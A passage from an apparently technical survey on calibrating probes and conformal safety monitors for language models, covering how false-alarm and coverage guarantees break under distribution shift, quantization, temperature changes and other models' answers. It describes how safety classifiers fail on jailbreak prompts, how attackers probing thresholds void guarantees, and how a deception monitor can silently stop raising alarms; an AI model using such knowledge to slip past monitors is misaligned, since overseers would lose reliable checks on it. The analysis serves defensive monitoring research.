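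On 27 text-classification datasets, this cut the compute needed to run the model by 65% on average. Accuracy rose by about half a point on average, and the largest loss on any dataset was under 1.4 points. For the multiple-choice and sentiment datasets, Ashok and May also trained and calibrated probes on every dataset except the one they tested. Accuracy then fell by 2.3 points on average, and compute fell by 81%.

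These accuracy figures are weaker evidence about the probe than they seem. The probe was meant to predict the model's answer, right or wrong. The model was more likely to be wrong on questions where the probe mispredicted it, so using the probe's answer instead lowered accuracy only a little and sometimes raised it. By contrast, every misprediction is an error for a monitor that predicts refusals or rule-breaking.

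Ashok and May tested several targets of that sort, with a required accuracy of 90% on the cases the probe accepts.

| What the probe predicted | Share of cases accepted | Accuracy on accepted cases |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model declines an unanswerable question | over 15% and over 44% on two datasets | over 90% |
| Whether it refuses a harmful request | over 83% | over 90% |
| Whether its output breaks a required JSON format | over 8% on two datasets, none on a third | at least 84% |

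Ashok and May's probes did no better than chance at predicting whether the model would answer a multiple-choice question incorrectly. Mishra and colleagues' medical probes had an easier task, because they read the activations after the model had seen a proposed answer. Ashok and May's probes also did somewhat worse on inputs that led to longer outputs.

### The rule behind the 90%

Ashok and May cite the coverage theorem and describe their probes as having a provable guarantee. The rule they used to choose the cutoff is a different one. They took the lowest cutoff q for which

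(correct validation cases with top probability ≥ q) / (all validation cases with top probability ≥ q) ≥ 0.9.

If no cutoff passed, the probe deferred on everything.

This rule aims at accuracy among accepted cases, which is probably what a user wants but is not what the theorem bounds. On the multiple-choice datasets the probes accepted 37% of cases on average. If deferring counts as accepting every label, 90% coverage would allow errors on 10% of all cases, and therefore on 27% of the accepted ones. (The symbol α adds to the confusion. It is the tolerated error in the theorem and the required accuracy in the rule, so the paper's setting of α = 0.9 would promise only 10% coverage if one put it into the theorem.)

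The cutoff rule also treats the validation accuracy as the true accuracy. If 90 of 100 accepted validation cases are right, the true accuracy could plausibly be as low as 84%. The (n + 1) in the conformal formula adjusts for the finite sample, but the cutoff rule has no such adjustment.

Trying many cutoffs and keeping the lowest one that passes makes the problem worse. Suppose a probe is right 85% of the time at every level of confidence, so no cutoff should pass. If a cutoff accepts 20 validation cases, the probe still has a 40% chance of getting at least 18 right. Trying several cutoffs raises the chance that at least one passes by luck. The formula as written also sets no minimum number of accepted cases, so a single confident, correct prediction counts as 100% accuracy.

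This may explain the 84% on the JSON task, since the probe missed its 90% target there without any deliberate shift. The shortfall may also be noise, because the probe accepted few cases.

A guarantee for accepted cases is possible, but each cutoff then has to pass a test. The developer fixes a list of K cutoffs before looking at the validation labels. Suppose a cutoff accepts m validation cases, e of them wrong. If its true error rate were 10% or more, the chance of seeing so few errors would be at most

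Σ C(m, j) 0.1ʲ 0.9ᵐ⁻ʲ, summed over j = 0, …, e.

The developer keeps the cutoff only if this sum is at most δ/K, where δ is the tolerated chance of keeping any bad cutoff. This test is much stricter than the original rule. With 100 accepted cases, the original rule allows 10 errors, while the test at 95% confidence allows 4 for one fixed cutoff and 2 for each cutoff when testing 20. A cutoff that accepts fewer than 29 cases fails the test even with no errors.

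*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) describes a similar correction for monitors of models that control robots. A threshold is accepted only if it passes a test at a preset error level, and the monitor abstains if no threshold passes.

Even the corrected rule's guarantee would hold only if new cases came from the same population as the validation cases. The 2.3-point loss on unfamiliar datasets is a useful measurement, but no version of the rule could have guaranteed that result.

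### How far a shift can raise the error rate

There is a bound that holds for any shift. The total variation distance between two distributions P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event:

TV(P, Q) = max over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|.

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. "The monitor raises an alarm" is one such event. If harmless cases from the old population trigger it with a probability of at most α, harmless cases from the new population trigger it with a probability of at most

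α + TV(old, new).

With a distance of 0.1, a 5% false-alarm rate can therefore rise to as much as 15%, and 90% coverage can fall to 80%. Mandap and colleagues prove this for a new case that is independent of the calibration set. The α in the bound is again an average over calibration sets, so an operator with an unlucky set starts from a rate above α.

The bound can be nearly exact. Suppose that 90% of harmless traffic stays the same and 10% now comes from a new customer whose requests all trigger the alarm. The distance is at most 0.1, so the bound on the false-alarm rate is at most 15%, and the actual rate is 0.9 × 5% + 10% = 14.5%. This is also one of the few cases where an operator can put a number on the distance, because the new customer's share of traffic is known.

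More often the bound is very loose. In the earlier example of normally distributed scores, an update that added 1 to every score raised the FPR from 1% to 9.2%. The distance between the old and new score distributions is 0.38, so the bound allows an FPR of up to 39%. *C-GRPO* (2026) reports results for a model calibrated on school maths problems with a target coverage of 88%. Its coverage stayed well above the lower bound on all the other tests, even on graduate-level science questions.

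The larger problem is that hardly anyone knows the distance. Calculating it requires the probability of every possible event under both distributions, and a sample of texts provides very little information about those probabilities. Two samples of long prompts usually share no prompts, even if they come from the same source, and a small sample can completely miss a rare kind of request. Mandap and colleagues conclude that one cannot certify the distance from a small deployment sample without assuming something about what the new data can look like.

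The distance between scores is never larger than the distance between texts, and it is much easier to estimate. But the bound on false alarms requires the scores of new harmless cases, and the operator doesn't yet know which new cases are harmless. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about coverage, where the score depends on a true answer that nobody has yet.

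Lower bounds on the distance are easier to estimate and can be discouraging. In the email data, a simple classifier could tell which collection an email came from with 97.7% accuracy. If it were as accurate on two equally common collections, the distance between them would be at least 0.95. For a 1% target, the guaranteed upper bound would then be at least 96%.

### What happened to the guarantees on new data

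The actual damage in the email tests was far smaller. Bista and colleagues calibrated on legitimate emails from one collection and tested on legitimate emails from another, with a target false-alarm rate of 1%. BERT, a small text classifier, flagged 2.1% (about 17 of 801 emails) when calibrated on Enron's emails and tested on SpamAssassin's. GPT-4o flagged 1.7% in the opposite direction, and Claude stayed below 1% in both. Twice the intended number of false alarms is a nuisance for reviewers, but well short of a complete failure.

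Lin and colleagues ran a broader test on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions. For each of 16 open models, they calibrated on one of 17 subjects and tested on another, using all 272 ordered pairs and a target coverage of 90%. Every model had some pairs with coverage well below 90%. For several models, the median coverage across pairs was also below 90%.

**Filters for false claims.** A conformal factuality filter splits a model's answer into separate claims, scores each one, and deletes those with low scores. It guarantees that, with probability 1 − α, all the remaining claims are true. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) calibrated such filters separately on two sets of 50 examples. GPT-4 had written one set for an earlier paper, and the other came from the model and task under test. The tasks were short biographies, maths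 problems and questions from a search engine.

With the GPT-4 examples, the share of answers without false claims could fall below the target, mostly when the target was high. The drop was largest on maths. The two calibration sets were about equally small, so sample size alone can't explain the difference. A few filters, which used a small model to check claims against a reference text, still worked on answers from Qwen3-4B, but they deleted many true claims. These filters behaved differently on answers from two other models.

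Chen and colleagues also replaced some true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones, and the share of fully true answers fell sharply. Adding false claims to the calibration set in the same proportion brought the share back up to the target. It recovered because the filter deleted every claim in many answers, and an empty answer counts as true. An operator who checked only whether the guarantee held would not have seen that so many answers were empty.

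A guarantee can fail even when the inputs stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) kept the model's trained weights and the test questions fixed and varied quantization and temperature, which companies often change to save money or adjust outputs. Quantization stores the weights with fewer bits. Temperature divides the model's raw scores for the next token before they become probabilities, so a low temperature makes the probabilities more extreme.

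Changing the temperature can void a guarantee even if the model still ranks the same answer first. Suppose a wrong answer leads the right one by 2 in raw score. At temperature 2, the right answer has a probability of 27% and a conformal score of 0.73. At temperature 0.5, its probability is under 2% and its score is 0.98. A threshold of 0.8 set at temperature 2 would accept the right answer at that temperature but reject it at 0.5. Adding a constant to every score also preserves the ranking while making the old threshold invalid.

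The audit covered eight models with up to about 7 billion parameters, four datasets, and every combination of three quantization modes and four temperatures. The target coverage was 90%. The table gives the average coverage over models when the deployed model used 4-bit weights and a temperature of 0.5.

| Dataset | Same settings | Other settings, average | Other settings, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
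| MMLU-Pro | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

On the fourth dataset, which tests commands for a phone, the average loss was only a few points. When Doula and Mühlhäuser kept the deployed model at 4 bits and averaged over its temperatures, worst-case coverage on DBpedia-14 was 22% for one model and 89% for another. They found no ordering of the settings that would let an operator predict how much coverage would fall, and some mismatches raised it.

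They also conclude that quantization and temperature can each cause the problem alone. Their main experiments don't quite show this, because they held one setting fixed only for the deployed model, while the calibration runs varied in both.

The effect of changing temperature or quantization depends on what a monitor reads. Temperature acts after the model has computed its activations, so it can't affect a probe that reads only the prompt, but it directly affects a monitor based on token probabilities. Quantization also changes the activations, so a probe's threshold needs rechecking after a switch from 16-bit to 4-bit weights, even if the company doesn't consider this a new model.

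An operator who knows every setting that might be in use can protect coverage by calibrating once for each and keeping the largest threshold. A larger threshold accepts every label that a smaller one does, so coverage is at least 90% in each setting. This worked in nearly all of Doula and Mühlhäuser's tests, though it meant accepting more labels. Pooling the calibration data from all twelve settings gave only 69% coverage on MMLU-Pro, because a pooled threshold guarantees 90% only on average over the same mix of settings.

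**Answers from other models.** The surrounding conversation can change coverage, just as a setting can. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, calibrated four open models on questions that each model answered alone. They then repeated the questions after a conversation in which other models all gave the same wrong answer, and coverage fell from 90% to 74%. When the other models agreed on the right answer, coverage rose to about 94%. Because the questions were identical, reweighting the calibration questions to resemble the new ones would have corrected nothing.

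## Correcting for a shift with reweighting and feedback

An operator can try to repair a conformal guarantee after a shift by giving more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones, by estimating how far the base rate has moved, or by adjusting the threshold as they learn of errors. Each repair relies on an assumption about the shift or the labels. A bound from learning theory shows why unlabelled data alone can't be enough.

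### The term that needs new labels

Ben-David and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, considered a classifier h from a fixed family, such as all linear probes on one layer. They proved that

error on new data ≤ error on old data + ½d + λ.

- The error on old data is the share of old cases that h gets wrong, which held-out labelled cases can measure.
- ½d compares the two input distributions. Take any two classifiers in the family and find how often they disagree on old inputs and on new inputs. ½d is the largest gap between those two rates for any pair.
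- λ is the lowest combined error, old plus new, that any single classifier in the family can achieve.

To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. On new data, h can be wrong only if h* is wrong or the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most ½d higher on new data than on old data, and on old data they disagree only when one of them is wrong. Adding these up gives the bound.

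Unlike total variation distance, which covers every possible event, ½d covers only the events that a pair of these classifiers can pick out, so it can be estimated from enough unlabelled inputs, at least for a simple family. But λ includes an error rate on new data, which depends on the labels. Suppose a probe is wrong on 5% of old cases and the new inputs have exactly the same distribution. If the labels still relate to the inputs as before, the probe's error is still 5% and λ is at most 10%, but if every label has flipped, its error is 95% and λ is 100%. An operator can't tell which has happened from any amount of unlabelled data. Real concept shifts are milder. For example, a probe might have learned to detect a theatrical tone that went with lying in its training data but goes with harmless role play in use.

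The bound doesn't help much in setting a threshold, because it weights misses and false alarms equally. If 1% of cases are deceptive, a monitor that never raises an alarm has an error of only 1%. The bound is useful because it shows that every correction has to replace λ with an assumption or with new labels.

| Correction | What it assumes | Data it needs | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
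| Reweight old cases | Inputs relate to labels as before, and the old data include every kind of new case | Labelled old cases and unlabelled new ones | A few cases hold most of the weight, or all weights are equal despite an obvious shift |
| Match a new mix of subgroups | New traffic contains only old subgroups, in new proportions | Labelled old cases from every subgroup, and new inputs | New inputs that resemble no subgroup |
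| Correct the base rate | Cases within each class look the same as before | Old TPR and FPR, and the new flag rate | Estimates below 0 or above 1, or different estimates at different thresholds |
| Adjust from feedback | The labels are right | The true label of each new case, soon after it arrives | A threshold that swings widely, or audits that find errors missing from the labels |

### Weighting old cases to resemble new ones

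Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, extended conformal prediction to covariate shift. Their method gives each case a weight equal to the density ratio

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x),

so an input that is ten times as common in new traffic gets a weight of 10.

To see why this works, shuffle n calibration cases together with one new case. Without a shift, each of the n + 1 cases is equally likely to be the new one, which is the ranking argument behind split conformal prediction. With a shift, the probability density for "case i is the new one" is the product of all the old densities, times w(xᵢ), because the ratio swaps one old density for a new one. The product is the same for every i, so

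Pr(case i is the new one) = w(xᵢ) / Σ w(xⱼ), summed over all n + 1 cases.

The labels drop out because they depend on the inputs in the same way before and after. For an alarm with harmless calibration cases, the p-value of a new case x with score s becomes

p = (w(x) + weight of calibration cases scoring ≥ s) / (w(x) + weight of all calibration cases),

and the monitor raises an alarm if p ≤ α. Setting every weight to 1 gives back the ordinary conformal p-value. Under covariate shift, the ratio among harmless cases differs from the ratio for all traffic only by a constant, which cancels, so the operator doesn't need to know which new cases are harmless.

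The density ratio w(x) is rarely known, but a classifier trained to tell old inputs from new ones can estimate it. If c(x) is the classifier's probability that x is new, then c(x)/(1 − c(x)) is proportional to w(x).

Tibshirani and colleagues tried this on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, with five input variables and a target coverage of 90%. After an artificial covariate shift, ordinary conformal prediction covered 82.2% of cases on average. The true weights brought this to 90.8% and estimated weights to 91.0%. Coverage varied more from trial to trial than it did without a shift, because weighting makes the calibration set behave like a smaller one. A common rule of thumb for its effective sample size is

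n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw².

In the earlier example, security requests rise from 5% to 50% of harmless traffic, so each security request gets a weight of 0.50/0.05 = 10 and each other request gets 0.50/0.95, or about 0.53. A calibration set of 1,000 harmless requests has 50 of the first kind and 950 of the second. The weights sum to 1,000 and their squares to about 5,263, so n_eff is 190. Reweighting also makes it harder to flag a new security request. With a 1% budget and no weights, the monitor flags a request if at most nine calibration scores are at least as high as the request's. With weights, a new security request's own weight of 10 is already 0.99% of the total weight of 1,010, so the monitor can flag it only if it outscores all 1,000 calibration cases.

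If the calibration set comes from traffic with no security requests, the true ratio for a security request is infinite and its p-value is 1. The monitor then never flags a security request, which keeps false alarms within the limit but provides no protection. Software usually caps the estimated weights, which hides the problem because the monitor keeps raising alarms, but at a threshold set without any security requests.

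The theorem also requires that the new inputs don't depend on the calibration data. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) uses the term feedback covariate shift for cases where they do depend on it. Attackers who test which requests get through create this dependence, because the threshold they are testing comes from the calibration data.

### Density ratios for text

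Five input variables are easier to handle than a language model's activations, which can have thousands of dimensions. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) found that the weights can stop working without any visible error. Leong calibrated four safety classifiers on 300 harmless prompts each, then switched to harmful ones, including jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards). A logistic regression estimated the ratios from the classifiers' internal representations, which have 768 to 4,096 dimensions.

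For three of the four classifiers, the regression separated old prompts from new ones perfectly. It therefore gave every calibration prompt a ratio near zero, and the software raised each one to the minimum allowed weight of 0.1. Because the weights were all equal, the reweighting favoured no calibration prompt over another. The effective sample size was 300 out of 300, which would normally be reassuring, but here it was only a result of the equal weights.

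Compressing the representations to 32 dimensions largely fixed this on the jailbreaks. Coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard 3 and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma, against a target of 90%. At 128 dimensions, the weights were equal again for both models. These gains are weaker evidence than they look because the calibration prompts were all harmless and the new prompts were all harmful. The labels changed along with the inputs, so the theorem doesn't apply.

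Leong also ran a control on one of the affected classifiers by randomly splitting a single set of harmless prompts into "old" and "new". The regression reached 94% accuracy on the prompts it was fitted to, but an AUROC of only 0.53 on held-out prompts. An operator can make the same comparison before trusting any weights. The control also shows how easily a small sample can exaggerate ½d.

Lin and colleagues designed their method for this problem and tested it on the pairs of MMLU subjects where ordinary conformal prediction often fell short of 90%. A small text model turned each question into 384 numbers, and a classifier used them to estimate the ratios. They also replaced the new question's own weight, which can be very large, with the largest weight in the calibration set. Median coverage rose for all 16 models, and fewer of the 272 subject pairs fell below 90%. The gains were largest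 where ordinary coverage had been worst, but the method accepted somewhat more answers per question.

Their analysis also gives a practical limit on the effective sample size, n_eff. At a 90% target, the threshold is always infinite if n_eff is below 9 and always finite if it is 81 or more. Between those values, whether the threshold is finite depends on how uneven the weights are. But replacing the new question's weight gives up the exact guarantee. Lin and colleagues can prove only 90% minus a term for how much the scores differ between subjects, which again depends on the unknown answers. The method also needs a batch of new questions before it can score any of them.

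### Unknown mixtures of familiar inputs

Estimating a ratio is easier when the new traffic only changes the proportions of familiar kinds of input. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* proposes training a classifier to recognise each kind, using it to estimate the new mix, and weighting the calibration cases to match. The coverage guarantee requires the classifier's estimates to be right on average for every possible mix, a much weaker condition than being right about each input. In one image test with 26 kinds of input and a 90% target, average coverage was close to target with or without the correction, but the correction reduced the standard deviation of coverage across 100 mixes from 2.6 points to 0.6.

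The language test used a variant that works even when the kinds of question aren't known. Llama 3 8B answered trivia and school maths questions, and the monitor had to catch a chosen share of its false answers. For each new question, the variant kept only the most similar calibration questions and gave the closest ones the most weight. Across 100 mixes of trivia and maths questions, the variant's TPR varied less than the standard method's.

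This is encouraging but fairly mild, since trivia and maths are easy to tell apart. The paper's guarantees don't cover the variant. Because the variant sets the threshold from false answers only, it controls the TPR, but the FPR can still rise.

### Estimating a new base rate

Under label shift, TPR and FPR stay the same, so the share of cases that a monitor flags reveals the base rate. If a share π of new cases has the target behavior, the flag rate is

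q = π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR,

and solving for π gives

π = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

With a TPR of 80%, an FPR of 5% and a flag rate of 12.5%, π is (0.125 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05) = 10%. Then (0.10 × 0.80)/0.125 = 64% of alarms are correct.

The operator can also use π to correct the monitor's probabilities, by multiplying the odds of each prediction by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old. If half the training cases were positive and 10% of the new ones are, the ratio is 1/9, and a predicted probability of 90% becomes 50%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook, traces the version of weighted conformal prediction for this kind of shift to Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021).

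The formula goes wrong when anything besides the base rate has changed.

| What changed | Flag rate | Estimated π | True π |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the base rate | 12.5% | 10% | 10% |
| The FPR also rose to 10% | 12.5% | 10% | 3.6% |
| Half the bad cases are a new kind that scores like harmless cases | 8.75% | 5% | 10% |

Repeating the estimate at other thresholds is an easy check, because under pure label shift every threshold should give the same π, up to sampling noise. This will often reveal a rise in the FPR. It won't reveal the new kind of bad case in the last row, which operators should worry about most, because the scores of such cases are indistinguishable from those of harmless cases at every threshold.

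The estimate of π is also less reliable when the monitor is weak or the behavior is rare. With 1,000 new cases, the flag rate in the example has a standard error of about 1 point, which gives the estimate a standard error of 1.4 points. If the TPR were only 15%, the estimate's standard error would be about 10 points. For a behavior with a true base rate of 0.1%, an error of 0.1 points in the FPR moves the estimate by more than the base rate.

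In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) tested a similar correction on Jev, a commercial language model that returns probabilities for options the user supplies. They resampled five labelled datasets so that only the class frequencies changed, which guarantees label shift. Their correction starts with a guess at the old class frequencies, rescales the model's probabilities, averages them over the new cases to better estimate the new frequencies, and repeats. Jev had no training data for these tasks, so the old frequencies were unknown, and they used its average prediction on unlabelled development data as the starting guess.

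Across 50 changed class mixes, the correction cut expected calibration error (ECE) by 2.7 points on financial sentiment and 1.8 points on hate speech. It had no clear effect on the other three datasets. On those first two tasks, the changed base rate was a smaller problem than the miscalibration Jev already had. Even without a shift, its ECE was 9.5 points on financial sentiment and 27.9 on hate speech, and recalibrating on labelled data reduced the error under shift much more than the correction did.

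An alarm threshold set using only harmless cases needs no correction for label shift, because the base rate doesn't affect the false positive rate. *Null-Calibrated Conformal Selection via Target-Membership Scores* (Choi, 2026) measured the effect of this choice in simulations and molecule screening, but not on language models. The task was to select targets from a pool while keeping the share of wrong selections at 10%. In one simulation, non-targets made up 20% of the calibration data but 80% of the new pool. A method calibrated on both classes found 95% of the targets, but 30.4% of its selections were wrong. Calibrating only on non-targets reduced the share of wrong selections to 4.0%, but the method then found only 63% of the targets.

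This protection disappears if the non-targets themselves change. When Choi calibrated on an unrepresentative sample of non-target molecules, 20.6% of the second method's selections were wrong. Calibrating instead on 500 randomly chosen, labelled molecules from the new population lowered this to 7.3%, but the method then found only 14% of the targets.

### Adjusting the threshold from feedback

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, make no assumption about the shift and require labels instead. After each case, the system learns the true label and sets errₜ to 1 if that label was outside the accepted set and 0 if it was inside. It then updates

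αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here α is the target error rate, αₜ is the error level used to set the threshold for case t, and γ is the step size. With a target of 10% and γ = 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès used, each error lowers αₜ by 0.45 points and each success raises it by 0.05. These changes cancel out when one case in ten is an error.

The long-run guarantee follows from adding up the updates. If αₜ falls below 0, the system accepts every label and can't make an error, so αₜ rises again. If it goes above 1, the system accepts nothing and αₜ falls. It therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ, and after T cases

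|average error − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT).

With α₁ = 10% and γ = 0.005, the right-hand side is 181/T. The average error could still be 18 points off target after 1,000 labelled cases, and 1.8 points after 10,000. Raising the step size γ to 0.05 would tighten the bound to 1.9 points after 1,000 cases, but a single error would then move αₜ by 4.5 points. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) describes the method as highly sensitive to the step size and lists several later methods that address this problem.

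The guarantee applies only to average coverage. A useless system that accepted every label in 90% of cases and no label in the rest would satisfy it perfectly. Gibbs and Candès's method did much better when predicting the daily volatility of 12 stocks. Its coverage over two-year windows varied around 90% by about as much as chance alone would produce, while a fixed method failed badly on some stocks, including Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis.

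A stock price forecast can be checked against the correct answer every day. Some monitors can be checked almost as easily. If a monitor predicts refusal, the model's answer shows within seconds whether the prediction was right, unless the alarm blocked the request. False alarms are also fairly easy to track if people review every alarm and the target behavior is rare, since nearly all the unflagged cases are then harmless. Missed cases are much harder to track. Leong notes that labels in production safety systems typically don't arrive in real time, so a failure may go unnoticed for days or weeks.

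For deception, the label may never arrive or may be wrong, because a reviewer has to tell a lie from an honest mistake, and a successful lie looks like an honest answer. These labelling errors push the alarm threshold the wrong way. Suppose an operator uses the update to hold missed lies at 10%, but reviewers only recognise lies that the monitor flagged. Every recorded lie then counts as caught, so αₜ keeps rising, and the threshold rises with it. With γ = 0.005, αₜ would go from 10% to 100% after 1,800 recorded lies, and the monitor would stop raising alarms while its recorded miss rate stayed at zero. Auditing a random sample of unflagged answers would slow this down, but only for lies that the auditors can recognise.

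## Testing error predictors on new tasks

Wrong answers are easier to label than lies because many tasks come with an answer key. A team can collect thousands of a model's answers on a new task, grade them, and check whether an error predictor still works.

To learn how well an error predictor works on a new task, a team has to keep a whole dataset out of training and out of the choice of layer and threshold. *LLM Microscope* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) used the activations of six models to predict whether their answers were correct, with about 75% accuracy. But the training and test questions came from the same collections, so the classifiers could have relied on quirks of those collections.

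### Early tests on unfamiliar data

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) compared ways of estimating a neural network's uncertainty when its inputs change. The image tests used 16 types of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths. Temperature scaling, a common way to correct a network's probabilities, divides its raw scores by one constant, chosen so that the probabilities fit a validation set. The corrected probabilities were accurate on ordinary test images, but their expected calibration error (ECE) rose significantly as the distortions got stronger. Averaging the predictions of several independently trained networks worked better under strong distortion, and five networks gave most of the benefit.

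A year later, in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) tested whether a language model could decline the questions it would get wrong. They trained BERT on one collection of reading questions, then tested it on an equal mix of questions from that collection and a second one. A separate error predictor used seven simple features, including the length of the answer and BERT's five highest probabilities.

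With an error predictor trained only on the first collection, the system could answer 53.7% of the questions while keeping 80% accuracy. Replacing half of the predictor's training questions with ones from a third collection raised this to 56.1%. Using BERT's own top probability instead gave only 48.2%, and a perfect error predictor would have given 74.9%. These figures are averages over 20 pairings of datasets.

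In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a 52-billion-parameter model to predict whether it would answer a question correctly. The table shows AUROC for a version trained only on trivia questions and for one trained on the first four tasks together.

| Task | Trained on trivia | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
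| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Last word of a passage | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| School maths problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Only the last row is a fair test of broader training on a new task, because neither version had trained on school maths. Broader training raised AUROC considerably there, but it was still well below its level on familiar tasks. The predicted probabilities were less reliable than the ranking. The trivia-trained version gave uniformly low probabilities on the passage task and was mostly underconfident on school maths. The version with broader training was overconfident on school maths.

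### Medical questions, one change at a time

Later work on probes gave conflicting results. For example, according to Mishra and colleagues, Orgad and colleagues (2025) reported that truthfulness probes transfer only between tasks that need similar skills. Such results are hard to interpret because two datasets usually differ in topic, writing style and how their creators invented the wrong answers, and a failed transfer doesn't show which difference caused it.

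Mishra and colleagues designed their medical tests to separate these differences. They took 500 questions from MedQA, a collection of US medical licensing questions, and paired each with its correct answer and one wrong option. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then rewrote every pair in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's plain language, a doctor's clipped notes, and internet slang. For each of four open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, they trained a probe on the textbook versions of 400 questions and tested it on the other 100 in all four styles, so only the writing style differed between tests.

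To test across medical specialties, they kept the textbook style but trained the probes on seven specialties and tested them on eight others. Finally, they applied the original probes to two other exam collections: the medical part of MMLU, and MedMCQA, which comes from Indian entrance exams.

| Test data | Mean AUROC | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| New questions, textbook style | 0.775 | |
| Patient's language | 0.728 | 0.047 |
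| Internet slang | 0.696 | 0.079 |
| Clinical notes | 0.631 | 0.144 |
| New specialties | 0.753 | 0.031 |
| MMLU, medical part | 0.65 | 0.12 |
| MedMCQA | 0.561 | 0.21 |

(The specialty probes had their own baseline of 0.784.)

The average drop across styles was about 0.10, but this isn't directly comparable to the much larger drop on MedMCQA because Mishra and colleagues chose the layers differently. For each style, they reported the layer that did best on that style's test questions, which an operator couldn't know in advance. For the new exam collections, they fixed the layer using only textbook questions. Under that same rule, the average drop across styles was 0.160, larger than the drop on MMLU.

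Mishra and colleagues tested whether question format caused the drop on MedMCQA by having Claude rewrite 100 of its short questions as MedQA-style patient stories with the same answers. The average question grew from 14 to 58 words, but AUROC barely changed, at 0.559 compared with 0.561 for the original questions. A sample this small could hide a small effect of format, but format doesn't explain most of the 0.21 drop. By elimination, they suspect that the drop comes from how MedMCQA's wrong answers are written.

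Answer length may explain part of the drop. Claude tended to make correct answers longer than wrong ones when it rewrote the MedQA items, so word count alone gives an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.77 on them. On the original MedMCQA items it gives 0.52, so a probe that had learned to use length would lose that clue. Mishra and colleagues argue that length can't affect their comparisons because they built all the test sets in the same way. They did so for the four styles, but not for the original MedMCQA items, which Claude had not rewritten.

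They also trained and tested probes on MedQA's original answers, where length is almost uninformative, and these reached an AUROC of only 0.653. Measured from 0.653, the fall to 0.561 would be about 0.09, although the two figures come from different probes. When Claude rewrote MedMCQA's answers as well as its questions, the main probes reached 0.727, which is consistent with those probes having partly learned how Claude writes right and wrong answers.

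Unfamiliar wording doesn't reliably predict failure. Mishra and colleagues also tested 84 questions that members of the public posted on Reddit, which were further from MedQA on surface measures than either exam collection. AUROC was still about 0.69 for the two larger models, though it fell to 0.61 and 0.54 for the smaller ones. Some errors also had little to do with the dataset. The probe for Llama-3-8B gave a 0.000 probability of being correct to a correct answer stating that the drug bromocriptine was not the likely cause of a patient's symptoms. Other correct answers containing "not" were also among the probe's most confident mistakes.

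The probes' probabilities were poor even before the style changed. ECE averaged 0.231 on textbook questions and 0.341 over all four styles. Mishra and colleagues tried two repairs, fitted on half of the held-out questions:

- Platt scaling fits a logistic curve from scores to probabilities. It cut the average ECE to 0.135.
- Isotonic regression fits a rising staircase, which is more flexible but needs more data. It cut the average only to 0.234, probably because it overfitted.

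Even after Platt scaling, only one of the 16 combinations of model and style had an ECE below the usual mark of 0.05.

For Llama-3-8B, the probability cutoff that best separated right from wrong answers also changed, from 0.64 for textbook prose to 0.97 for patients' language, 1.00 for clinical notes and 0.04 for slang. A cutoff chosen on textbook questions would be far too high for slang, even though AUROC on slang was still 0.70.

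### Ranking and probabilities across languages

Paganelli, Civelli and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing*, give a small example of why ranking and calibration need separate measures. Suppose a model solves 75% of the problems in an easy group and 25% of those in an equally large hard group. Three predictors then give these probabilities of success:

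| Predictor | Easy | Hard | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the average | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.250 |
| Overconfident | 100% | 0% | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.250 |
| Accurate | 75% | 25% | 0.75 | 0 | 0.188 |

The first predictor has a perfect ECE but doesn't separate easy problems from hard ones. The second ranks problems as well as the third, but its probabilities are too extreme. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). Lower is better, and only the third predictor scores well. The first two have the same Brier score, although one is poor at ranking and the other is poorly calibrated, so the Brier score can't replace the other measures.

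Paganelli and colleagues tested probes that predict whether a model will succeed before it starts to answer. Ashok and May's probes, which predicted behavior such as refusals well, had failed at a similar task with multiple-choice questions. Paganelli and colleagues used 3,000 maths problems in English and machine translations into nine other languages. Eight open model configurations each tried every problem five times. All ten versions of a problem were on the same side of the data split, so no probe was trained on a test problem in another language.

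The table gives averages over the nine languages other than English. All three kinds of probe had the same number of training examples.

| Training data | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 2,100 problems in English | 0.697 | 0.095 |
| 210 problems in each of ten languages | 0.724 | 0.038 |
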